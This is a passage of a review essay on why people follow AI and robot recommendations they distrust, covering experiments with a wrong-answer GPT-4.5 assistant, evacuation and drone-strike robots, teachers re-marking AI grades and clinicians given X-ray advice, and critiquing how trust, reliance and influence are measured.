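# How people follow machine recommendations they distrust

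## Trust, following and influence: the basic terms

Machines now give people a lot of advice, such as which route to take or what illness a patient might have, and people decide what to do with it. Lee and See (2004) concluded in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on automation, that people tend to rely on machines they trust and reject those they don't. In many cases, though, people also act on recommendations from systems they rate as poor, have watched fail, or feel unsure about.

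Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Undergraduates answered 30 reasoning questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five of the questions by text message with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. For one group of 37 students, the researchers had the assistant argue for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, the assistant disagreed with the student's answer, and 61% of the students switched to the assistant's. Afterwards, the group rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, with an average of 2.5 out of 7.

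### Attitude, behaviour and effect

Most researchers take their definition of trust from one of two papers. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing in 1995, define it as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the two with a simple model in which people form the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. The attitude is the more useful sense for studying why people follow advisers they distrust, because a willingness to rely is already close to relying. Researchers usually measure this attitude with a questionnaire.

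Reliance, or following, is the behaviour of acting on the machine's recommendation. With an autopilot or another machine that acts until somebody steps in, following means letting it carry on. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude leads to an intention to use it, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

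People can also rely on a machine without having a favourable attitude towards it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that somebody may think little of a system and still have to use it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) describe similar cases among computer science graduate students. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. Another admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." This student knew that AI made mistakes but liked being able to consult it without being judged.

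So trust and following can come apart in both directions:

| | Follows or uses the machine | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher trust** | Pilots trust the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and fail to intervene as it crashes the aircraft (Lee and See) | Operators trust an automated system and mean to use it, but lack the time to engage it (Lee and See) |
| **Lower trust** | A student thinks AI is bad at mathematics and turns to it late at night (Pal and colleagues) | Paper-mill operators reject automated controllers (Lee and See) |

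The puzzling case is in the lower left cell, and the interviews are fairly thin evidence for it. Pal and colleagues spoke to eight people, who described their own habits. The students said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. The researchers argue from this that trust in education depends on competence, while reliance depends on access and embarrassment. Eight interviews can suggest this but hardly establish it. "Reliance" also has a looser meaning in the interviews than in the experiment with GPT-4.5. A student who opens a chatbot at night has used it but may still discard what it produces, whereas the students in the experiment adopted a particular answer.

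Influence is the change a recommendation causes in a person's decision, compared with what they would have decided without it. A person can adopt the recommended answer even when the advice made no difference. Suppose a person and a program each get 70% of a set of two-option questions right, and their errors are unrelated. They will give the same answer to 58% of the questions (both right on 49%, both wrong on 9%) before the person sees any advice. A researcher who counted agreement as reliance would report a rate of 58% even if the advice had no effect. Raees and Papangelis object to using alignment with the AI as a measure for this reason, since it does not show how the advice affected people who were already right or already wrong.

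The 61% in the opening case overstates the assistant's influence for a related reason. The fifth question was the one the student had felt least sure about, among either their right answers or their wrong ones, and people who are guessing may well change their minds for no reason. Jones and colleagues allow for this by putting the probability of a chance switch at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the student's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A student who is certain never switches by chance, and a student with no idea switches half the time. Average confidence on these questions was 21% across the experiment, which gives a chance rate of about 40%. The assistant's influence was therefore nearer 20 percentage points than 61. That is still more than chance would readily produce, but the baseline is an assumption about how guessers behave, because no group of students answered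 the question a second time without talking to the assistant.

Deference is a narrower term. A person defers when they give up their own answer for the machine's because the two disagree. Someone who moves only partway towards a suggested number has been influenced but has not deferred.

### Three things called distrust

The word "distrust" covers at least three situations, and a study that demonstrates one of them may say nothing about the others.

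Reported distrust is a low rating of the machine's competence, fairness or trustworthiness by the person who receives the advice. The opening case fits this definition, with some reservations. The students gave the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7, while another group gave an always-right assistant 4.1. They also rated the frequency of its errors at 5.6 out of 7, so they had noticed them. But they filled in the questionnaire after the fifth conversation and its feedback, so the ratings cannot show what they thought when they switched. The 2.5 is also a group average, and the students who followed the assistant may have been the ones who thought more highly of it. The wording matters too, because a question about following the advice in a real situation measures how people predict they will behave, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Reported distrust also appears in a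 grading experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, which Dolan (2026) covered under the headline *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

A person has warranted distrust when they have good reason to distrust a machine, whatever they report. The reason might be a failure they have seen or a warning. *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (UC Merced, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers told participants that a robot had limited capabilities and could give wrong advice. About two-thirds changed their minds when it disagreed with them. The robot's advice was random, but the participants did not know that, so their reason to distrust it was the warning.

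A second experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how much warranted distrust can differ from reported distrust. They repeated the procedure with new students but gave no feedback. The assistant again argued for the wrong answer in four conversations, contradicting a confident correct answer in two of them and supporting a confident wrong one in the other two. This time 89% of the students switched to its answer in the fifth conversation. They rated its reliability at 3.9 on average, compared with 4.5 for an assistant that had been right every time, a difference that could be due to chance. The students did suspect the wrong assistant of somewhat more errors. But the reason to distrust it was mostly its record, which they could not check, so it would be odd to say that they followed a machine they distrusted.

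People can also follow a recommendation in momentary doubt, while still unsure of it. For example, a driver who is generally happy with her navigation system hesitates at an unlit turning but takes it anyway. She might rate the system highly, with good reason, and doubt only this one recommendation. Momentary doubt is easy to confuse with doubt about one's own answer, which the low confidence scores in the opening case measured before the conversations. Average confidence across the three groups in that experiment had risen from 21% to 76% by the end of the fifth conversation, so many of those students probably had little doubt of either kind by then.

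Published descriptions often don't specify the kind of distrust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier findings that people may accept advice "despite reservations about the system", which could describe either a low rating or a passing hesitation. Lee and See use "distrust" in another sense, to mean trust that falls short of what the machine can do. By their definition, a person distrusts a program if they expect 80% accuracy and it achieves 95%, but not if they correctly think it is useless.

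These differences affect what we can conclude from a result. If people follow a machine after rating it badly, something other than their opinion of it must have influenced them. If they follow a machine with a bad record but rate it well, the simplest explanation is that they missed or discounted the record, and their behaviour matches their opinion of it.

### How a judge-advisor experiment works

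To measure influence, a researcher needs to estimate what a person would have decided without the advice. Researchers usually do this with the judge-advisor system, a procedure psychologists developed to study advice between people. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) reviews its extension to machines. The participant is the "judge", who makes the decision, and the "advisor" only supplies a recommendation.

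A trial has three steps. The participant sees a problem and records a first answer, often with a confidence rating. Then the advice appears, and the participant gives a second answer, which counts as the decision. The first answer represents what the participant would have decided without advice, so the difference between the two answers estimates the advice's influence. Some experimenters then reveal the correct answer, which lets participants learn how good the advisor is. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used a similar multi-step procedure.

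Most of the information comes from disagreement trials, in which the advice contradicts the participant's first answer. When the advice matches that answer, participants nearly always keep it, so the final answer is the same whether they took the advice seriously or never read it, and only their confidence can change. When the advice differs, they have to either keep their answer or switch. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore measures a switch rate, the likelihood that people accept the AI's prediction when it disagrees with their first decision. For the same reason, Jones and colleagues had the assistant oppose every student in the fifth conversation.

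If a question has two options and only one is correct, either the person or the machine is right whenever they disagree. The person's decision to keep their own answer or switch to the machine's therefore makes the final answer either right or wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance.

Agreement trials can still affect how people treat the advisor later. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), whose work on human advisors Jones and colleagues discuss, found that people put more trust in advisors who confidently agreed with them. An advisor who shares a person's mistakes can therefore gain trust, at least until the person learns the right answers.

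With numerical estimates, people can also move part of the way, and a count of switches would miss this. The standard measure is the weight of advice (WOA), the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

WOA = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Say a participant guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets. A program suggests 140, and the participant settles on 110. The advice lay 40 away from the first guess and the participant moved 10, so

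WOA = (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 10/40 = 0.25.

A value of 0 means that the participant did not budge, 0.5 that they split the difference, and 1 that they adopted the program's number outright. If the program had also suggested 100, the denominator would be zero and the formula would give nothing, which is the numerical version of the trouble with agreement trials. The true number of sweets appears nowhere in the formula. A WOA of 0.25 is the same if the jar holds 90 and the advice made the estimate worse, or 150 and the advice made it better. (The measure has other limits, which matter once one compares studies.)

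### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Two research traditions lead to opposite expectations about how people respond to a machine that has just failed. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated suggestions over contrary evidence. The term comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits, where researchers worried that pilots would act on a faulty computer reading without checking their other instruments. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm when one would accept the same advice from a person. Jones and colleagues credit Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) with finding that people sometimes trust computers less than would be rational, and Logg and colleagues (2019) with evidence for the reverse, "algorithm appreciation". Baines and colleagues report that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisors more than against human ones.

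Research on automation bias suggests that people will keep following a machine after it errs, while research on aversion suggests that they will stop. These expectations conflict partly because the two bodies of research make different comparisons. Studies of aversion compare a machine with a human adviser, while studies of automation bias compare what people do with what the evidence in front of them supports. A person could give a program less weight than a human with the same record and still give it more than the record justifies.

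The 37 students in the opening case showed both patterns. Over the first four conversations, on questions they had felt sure about, the share who gave in when the assistant disagreed fell from 56% to 35%, as one would expect of people who learn from a machine's errors. The share rose to 61% in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues think this was probably because the students were much less confident in their own answers in that conversation.

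## Robots followed in simulated emergencies and drone strikes

The students who switched to GPT-4.5's answers risked only getting a reasoning question wrong. Robotics researchers have tried to find out whether people are more careful in simulated scenarios where a bad recommendation could kill people. Most participants followed the robot anyway, but few reported distrusting it, and it isn't clear how much danger they felt.

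### A robot in a smoky corridor

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes one of the best-known experiments, which took place in a real building. A robot secretly steered by an experimenter led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. For half of them it guided badly, for example by going round in circles in another room on the way. While the participants read an article and completed a survey, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. When the participants came out, the robot directed them away from the route they had come in by, contradicting an emergency exit sign, and all 26 followed it, including those it had guided badly.

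The 13 people who had watched the robot fail a few minutes earlier had good reason to distrust it, but they also had a reason to believe it. According to R&D World, the robot had "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT" on its body in red letters, so people may have assumed it was built to guide them in emergencies, even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms.

The group then tried more blatant failures on a few more people. In one follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in. GTRI, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, reported that furniture blocked the room, and that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. In another, the experimenter said that the robot was broken, and people accepted its guidance anyway. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot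 Trust Phenomenon*, later gave overall totals: 27 of 29 people followed the robot or stood by it after it had failed, and 13 of 13 did so when it had not. Taking away the 26 in the main experiment leaves 16 people for all the follow-ups together, which is too few to give a reliable rate for any one kind of failure. "Stood by it" also covers people who stayed next to the robot without going where it pointed. (Robinette told R&D World that three of the 42 left by the marked exit, one more than these totals allow.)

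Participants' answers about trust do not suggest that they followed a robot they distrusted. Most reported noticing its earlier mistake, but when the researchers asked whether they had trusted it, 81% indicated that following it meant they did. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this afterwards from their own behaviour. If so, the answer is weak evidence of their attitude in the corridor. Many also concentrated on the robot and failed to notice the exit sign, so they didn't realise they had a choice.

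A later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), again surprised people with a smoke alarm, this time while they were taking part in another robot experiment. The robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, some alone and some in groups, followed it. The experiment compared individuals with groups, and one approach to designing the robot with another. The results make it more believable that people readily follow such robots, but they don't show how much a previous failure matters.

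### The same emergency on a screen

The Georgia Tech group had expected a robot's failure to make people less willing to follow it, because that had happened in their earlier simulations. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two of these simulations. People recruited online steered through two mazes that looked like office floors, choosing before each one whether to have a robot guide them. A good robot went straight to the exit, while a bad one either wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Participants did not know that the robot would perform the same way in both rounds.

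In one version, participants had a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and ran out after 90. In the other, the researchers asked them to act as they would in a real emergency and gave them 60 seconds to get out and "survive". The results for the second maze cover only the people who had used the robot in the first.

| | Money bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot for the first maze | 84.9% of 106 people | 69.8% of 129 people |
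| Fall in use after a bad robot | 30% | 50% |
| Fall in reported trust after a bad robot | 53% | 53% |
| φ between use and reported trust, second maze | 0.422 | 0.745 |

The last row gives φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 if the variables are unrelated, and 1 if everybody who used the robot reported trusting it and nobody else did. In the simulated emergency, then, people mostly used the robot if they trusted it and stopped using it if they didn't.

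The bonus version is a closer example of people following a machine they distrust. Of the 60 people whose robot had failed, 42 used it again, and 20 of those 42 did not say that they trusted it. Those 20 include both people who denied trusting the robot and people who said trust had played no part in their decision. Twelve of the 20 said they were curious, and two said that the robot did better than they would alone. Wagner and colleagues later wrote that people who distrusted the robot kept using it because they thought it better than no guidance at all. But seven of the nine people who gave that reason had said they trusted the robot.

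The strong correlation in the emergency version is also open to doubt, because the survey asked people after the maze whether they had trusted the robot when they decided whether to follow it. Someone who had just used the robot might well say yes to sound consistent, as Wagner and colleagues think people did after the smoke experiment. We can't attribute the whole difference between the two versions to the imagined danger, since the emergency robot also had waving arms and a sign, and the time limit was different.

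### Why a corridor and a screen might give different results

The group also ran an online experiment with a story that closely matched the smoke experiment. A robot met participants at the entrance to a virtual office building and took a needlessly roundabout route to a meeting room. An emergency followed, and the robot offered to guide them out. Far fewer people trusted or followed this robot than one that had gone straight to the room, so the maze can't explain why online participants were more cautious.

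Wagner and colleagues consider several explanations. Participants in the corridor may have thought a robot that was bad at finding a meeting room could still guide them out. They may not have felt at risk, since several attributed the smoke to the experiment and others said they saw and smelled it but did not feel in immediate danger. Or the alarm may have made them focus on the most obvious route. The researchers cite earlier work that found people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions.

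The last explanation fits well with the unnoticed exit sign, and a difference in procedure also supports it. The online participants were asked directly whether they wanted the robot and were given examples in which people with bad robots did not survive. Nobody asked the participants in the corridor, where the robot was already pointing, and to reject it they had to think of another way out. An experiment that asked people in a smoky corridor to choose between the robot and the exit sign could test this.

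Another possibility is that a machine in the room has more influence than one on a screen. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, participants threw books in the trash when a robot beside them told them to, but not when it did so over a video link. Salem and colleagues (2015) found that people carried out a robot's odd request even after it had made errors. Robinette and colleagues note that this study treated compliance with the robot's suggestions as trust. That makes the result hard to use as evidence that people comply without trust, though it seems to match the result of the smoke experiment. People may also comply with an odd request out of politeness, or because they assume the experimenter wants them to.

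### Deciding whether to fire a missile

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of physical presence in simulated drone strikes. Their paper, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, reports the two experiments behind the UC Merced article about a robot that gave random advice. They published their predictions and methods for both experiments in advance (preregistration).

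In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemy fighters, and four with a tilde for civilians. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then disagreed in half of the trials and agreed in the other half, whether or not the participant was right. Participants answered and rated their confidence again, heard the robot's reaction, and decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They never learned whether they had been right.

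To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They explained that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe option. They also had the robot say that it could make mistakes and that the decision was the participant's.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults, online |
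| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Switchers' average confidence, before and after | 48.9, then 48.4 | 50.0, then 54.0 |

In the first experiment, about half of the students sat opposite a life-sized humanoid robot and the others saw the same robot projected on a screen. The two groups did not detectably differ in how often they switched, which is evidence against physical presence as the explanation for the smoke experiment's results. This evidence is not conclusive, because the robot was talkative and expressive even on the screen, and Holbrook and colleagues think this may have masked any effect of its being in the room.

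The second experiment varied how human the robot seemed. Participants switched in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, in 68.9% with a talking machine fitted with cameras, and in 65.1% when the same machine gave its verdicts in a text box. These small differences suggest that people responded mainly to the disagreement rather than to a face or voice.

The 41.3% accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the robot's advice was random, because it covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed. Participants' first answers were right about 65% of the time, so the opposite answer was right only about 35% of the time, and the more often they switched, the closer their accuracy came to 35%. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer in about 98% of cases and lost almost no accuracy. Over all 12 trials, accuracy therefore fell by about 12 percentage points in the second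 experiment and 9 in the first, roughly half the loss shown in the table.

In the first experiment, people who switched their answer after the robot disagreed had started out less confident than those who kept theirs, with an average rating of 49 compared with 66. They were no surer of the new answer than they had been of the old one. Holbrook and colleagues take this to mean that people went along with the robot while still unsure, at that moment, whether it was right. In the second experiment, however, confidence rose by four points after people switched.

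The robot may still have persuaded them, because the two confidence ratings are about opposite answers. Someone who is moderately confident at first that a building holds enemies, and later just as confident that it holds civilians, has changed their mind a good deal. If they had only been humouring the robot, we would expect them to be less confident in the new answer than in the old.

Participants' ratings of the robot are further evidence against reading these experiments as cases of distrust. After the trials, participants rated its intelligence at around 4 out of 5 on average, and those who rated it higher switched more often. In the second experiment, they also rated ability at this particular task, giving the robot 3.8 out of 5 and themselves 2.9. People with such opinions have an obvious reason to defer to the robot. Because the ratings came after the trials, some participants may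 have raised them to justify having switched, but there is no sign that they thought badly of the robot and followed it anyway.

Participants also had fairly weak grounds to distrust the adviser, since the warning they had heard would be true of any adviser. The researchers suggest that participants might have inferred that something was wrong with it from how often it disagreed with them. But participants got around 70% of the answers right and felt unsure about most of them. A good adviser would also have contradicted them fairly often, and without feedback they couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one.

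### Four imagined weeks with a feeding robot

The smoke and drone experiments each lasted a single session. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) looked at what happens as people get used to a machine. In the study, 110 people imagined a 28-day safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. For each day, they chose between a jungle trip, which came with videos and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village where they could phone to check on the cat. The cat could survive for two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks and then failed three days in a row, and 64 of the 110 imaginary cats died.

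Before the safari, half of the participants had watched a video of the robot botching a meal, and the others had seen it succeed. Trust was initially 3.5 out of 10 in the group that saw the failure and 6.5 in the other, but a week of successful feeding nearly closed the gap (6.8 and 7.6). In the group that had seen the failure, 52% of the cats died, compared with 64% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all participants, average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 over three weeks, while weekly checks fell from 3.2 to 2.3.

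Here, people's behaviour changed with their trust. In the fourth week, trust collapsed to 3.4, yet participants made only 2.6 checks. They gave that rating at the end of the week, after the failures, so it doesn't measure their trust on the days when they decided not to check.

It's also debatable whether the participants overtrusted the robot. After it had worked for 21 days, it was reasonable to expect it to work the next day, and only the researchers knew it was about to fail. But checking every second day would have been enough to save the cat whatever the robot did, and by the third week people were checking less often than that. Each check meant watching a boring video, so some of them may have skipped checks to avoid boredom, not because they trusted the robot. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that factors besides trust can produce this behaviour, and that the decision whether to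 check is only a stand-in for trust.

### How real were the stakes?

None of these experiments put anyone in danger, and research ethics would not allow it. The smoke experiment came closest, with a real corridor and alarm, but some participants guessed that the emergency was part of the study. Someone who suspects that a fire is staged can follow the robot without fear, even just out of curiosity. In the online mazes, people knew that nothing could hurt them, though many wrote that they had tried hard to survive. Participants in the feeding robot experiment said they behaved much as they would in reality, but more than half of them had no pet.

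The percentages from the drone experiments don't apply to real strikes. Holbrook and colleagues chose images that would leave people moderately sure of their answers, so that they would have some reason to defer to the machine and some reason not to. An easier task would probably have produced fewer switches. The researchers also say that the task does not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they recommend repeating the work with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. The experiments do show that when people make hard perceptual judgments without feedback, they change a large share of their answers after a machine confidently contradicts them, even if they are trying to do well.

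The evidence is mixed on whether real danger would make people more careful about following a robot. The online mazes offer some support for the idea, since a pretend emergency made people quicker to abandon a bad robot than the loss of a dollar did. Research on passivity in emergencies suggests the opposite, and Ullrich and colleagues suggest that danger could make people follow a robot more readily because they can share the blame with it. Robinette and colleagues say they can't tell whether the online experiments or the one in a corridor better predicts how people would behave in a real fire.

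A field study that Wagner and colleagues describe avoids part of this problem because its participants did not know they were in an experiment. A robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them opened the door anyway. They expressed more explicit doubt than the participants in the smoke or drone experiments, and any danger they perceived was real to them. But this was only 15 people, and the robot was asking for a favour, which people may grant for reasons that have little to do with whether they would take its advice.

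## Teachers, clinicians and lay people who follow AI advice they rate poorly

Few of the people who followed robots in the smoke and drone experiments said they thought badly of the robots. Other researchers have asked people more directly what they think of an AI adviser and compared their answers with what they did. Teachers, doctors and members of the public often rated AI below a human adviser but followed its advice about as much, and in one case slightly more. However, people can rate AI below a human without rating it poorly, and they can dislike AI grading in general but still think well of a particular grade.

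### One wrong mark with two labels

Goulas and colleagues asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to re-mark one exercise in their own subject. The exercise had five parts, and a list showed which were correct. Some teachers saw a version with four correct parts, which deserved 8 out of 10, and others saw a version with one, which deserved 2. An earlier grader had given both versions 5, so the mark was too harsh for the first and too lenient for the second. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given this mark, and the others that an algorithmic grading system had.

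They then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the correct one, in either direction:

gap = |teacher's grade − correct grade|

A teacher who left the mark at 5 had a gap of 3, and one who gave the correct grade had a gap of 0.

| | Mark too harsh (5, should be 8) | Mark too lenient (5, should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 677 | 662 |
| Average gap, mark from a colleague | 1.38 | 1.93 |
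| Average gap, mark from AI | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Estimated effect of the AI label | +0.30 | −0.11 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less when they thought it came from AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. The estimated difference is 0.30 marks, which is 22% of the gap found when they thought a colleague had given the mark. News reports quote the 22% figure. The estimate adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as age and how generously they had marked a practice exercise. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 marks, or about 14%. Either way, the AI label changed the average grade by a fraction of a mark, and most of the gap was there even when teachers thought a colleague had made the mistake.

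When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include effects as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two scenarios in a combined analysis, though the separate estimates are too imprecise to show it clearly.

No teachers graded the exercise without seeing a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much the 5 influenced them. Some may have had their own reasons to depart from the list, such as a habit of marking generously. The news site Silicon Canals suggests that generosity could explain why the gap was bigger for lenient marks, since raising a grade brings it closer to 8 but further from 2. The comparison between labels still holds because teachers in both groups saw the same work, so the 0.30 measures how much more an AI grader influenced them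 than a colleague who made the same mistake.

The researchers registered the experiment before it started. The public part of their entry, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a study of 600 teachers that compares having a human grade first with having an AI grade first, but it doesn't mention harsh and lenient marks. They may have planned to separate the two in the part that isn't public. A replication by another team would still be useful, since the effect appeared in only one of the two scenarios.

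### What the teachers thought of AI

At the end of the survey, teachers rated AI grading in general on a scale from −5 (most negative) to +5 (most positive). On whether AI could grade fairly, their average answer was almost exactly neutral (0.03). They were slightly unwilling to let it grade (−1.03) and had slightly stronger ethical objections (−1.33). Opinions varied widely. Nearly half of the teachers used generative AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, and about a quarter had never tried it.

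The teachers' reported distrust was mild and applied to AI grading as a practice. Their written comments partly explain it. Three-quarters of the comments that expressed reservations were about ethics, mainly AI's inability to consider a student's circumstances. One teacher asked how to grade a girl from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. A teacher with this worry could oppose AI grading and still believe that a program can count four correct answers out of five. The exercise in the experiment raised no such problem, so the teachers' main objection had little to do with the mark they had to check.

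The survey also asked teachers, after they had entered their own grade, to rate the particular grader's ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for its mark. They gave much lower ratings when they thought the grader was an algorithm, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. Megalokonomou told Dolan that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" and that this contrast between the teachers' ratings and their behaviour was the most surprising result.

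But the paper's explanation of the effect describes something different. Goulas and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate variable. For perceived ability, the calculation multiplies two quantities:

indirect effect = (change in ability rating due to the AI label) × (change in gap per extra point of ability)

For harsh marks, the indirect effect was 0.218 through ability and 0.143 through responsibility, or 73% and 47% of the total effect of 0.30. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated the two effects separately and the ratings overlap. Goulas and colleagues conclude that perceived ability and responsibility explain over half of the effect. They argue that teachers left more of a harsh AI grader's mark in place because they thought it was competent and accountable. In Monash Business School's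 *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou says, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings. If it is right, the teachers doubted AI grading in general but thought fairly well of this particular grader, so their behaviour was less contradictory than the headlines suggest. But Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated algorithms as less able than human graders in both scenarios, though the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. This makes the first quantity in the formula negative, so the product can be positive only if the second is negative too. Teachers who thought more of the grader's ability would then have corrected its mark more, which is the opposite of the proposed mechanism. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics is unlikely to account for the conflict, because the researchers assigned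 the labels at random.

The idea that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence has a similar problem, because according to the paper, the direction of the error affected their ratings of a human grader but not of an algorithm. This suggests that the difference in perceived ability was smaller for harsh marks because teachers thought less of a harsh colleague, not because a harsh machine impressed them. Perhaps they wanted to overrule a colleague who seemed unfair but didn't hold harshness against a program.

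The order of the questions adds to the uncertainty. Teachers gave the grade before they rated the grader, so the rating questions couldn't influence the grade. But as Silicon Canals points out, teachers who had just let a mark stand then had a reason to rate the grader well. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation results suggestive.

It's also unclear whether the teachers who distrusted AI were the ones who deferred to it. The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences between groups could be due to chance, but if they are real, much of the deference may have come from teachers who were comfortable with AI. The averages show only that a moderately sceptical profession corrected harsh AI marks a little less than a colleague's, not that individual teachers followed a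 grader they considered incompetent. A later experiment might help to settle this, since Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, registered a plan to measure perceived trust along with how often teachers accept or override AI grades.

### Doctors and nurses who noticed bad advice

In medicine, researchers have asked people to rate each piece of advice as they receive it, which is closer to the decision than asking about AI in general. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less expertise in reading X-rays. Each X-ray came with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants thought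 it came from an AI system and the other half thought it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants rated the quality of the advice and gave a final diagnosis.

The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when a label led them to think it came from AI, while the other doctors' ratings showed no significant difference. But the label had no detectable effect on the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. Radiologists did about 40% better when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other doctors did about 38% better.

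The radiologists rated AI advice lower than a colleague's but seem to have relied on both about equally. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists thought. They also suggest that some radiologists may have given the answer they considered socially acceptable. None of these explanations requires a radiologist to have followed advice they believed was bad.

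Participants noticed many of the mistakes. Radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than correct advice, and the other doctors rated it 0.4 points lower. Participants were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones, and Gaube and colleagues conclude that doctors often relied on inaccurate advice while feeling less sure about it. This momentary doubt about a particular case is separate from the radiologists' lower opinion of advice labeled as coming from AI.

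Individual doctors differed a lot. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of the cases with wrong advice, and 28% rejected the wrong advice both times. Among the other doctors, the figures were 42% and 17%. The advice may not have caused all of these errors, because some of the doctors might have missed the problem anyway. Nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so the 40% difference combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

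The radiologists' lower ratings of AI may not be stable either. A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), found only a marginal effect of the label on ratings, and diagnoses were more accurate when the advice was labelled as AI. All the advice in the follow-up was correct, which the researchers think could explain the difference, since people tend to be less forgiving of AI mistakes than of human ones.

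*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a small pilot study of what happens when people learn about an AI system's mistakes while using it. The 68 participants, 59 nurses and nine doctors, each read 21 short fictional cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. The AI's advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated it, and then found out whether it had been correct. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one.

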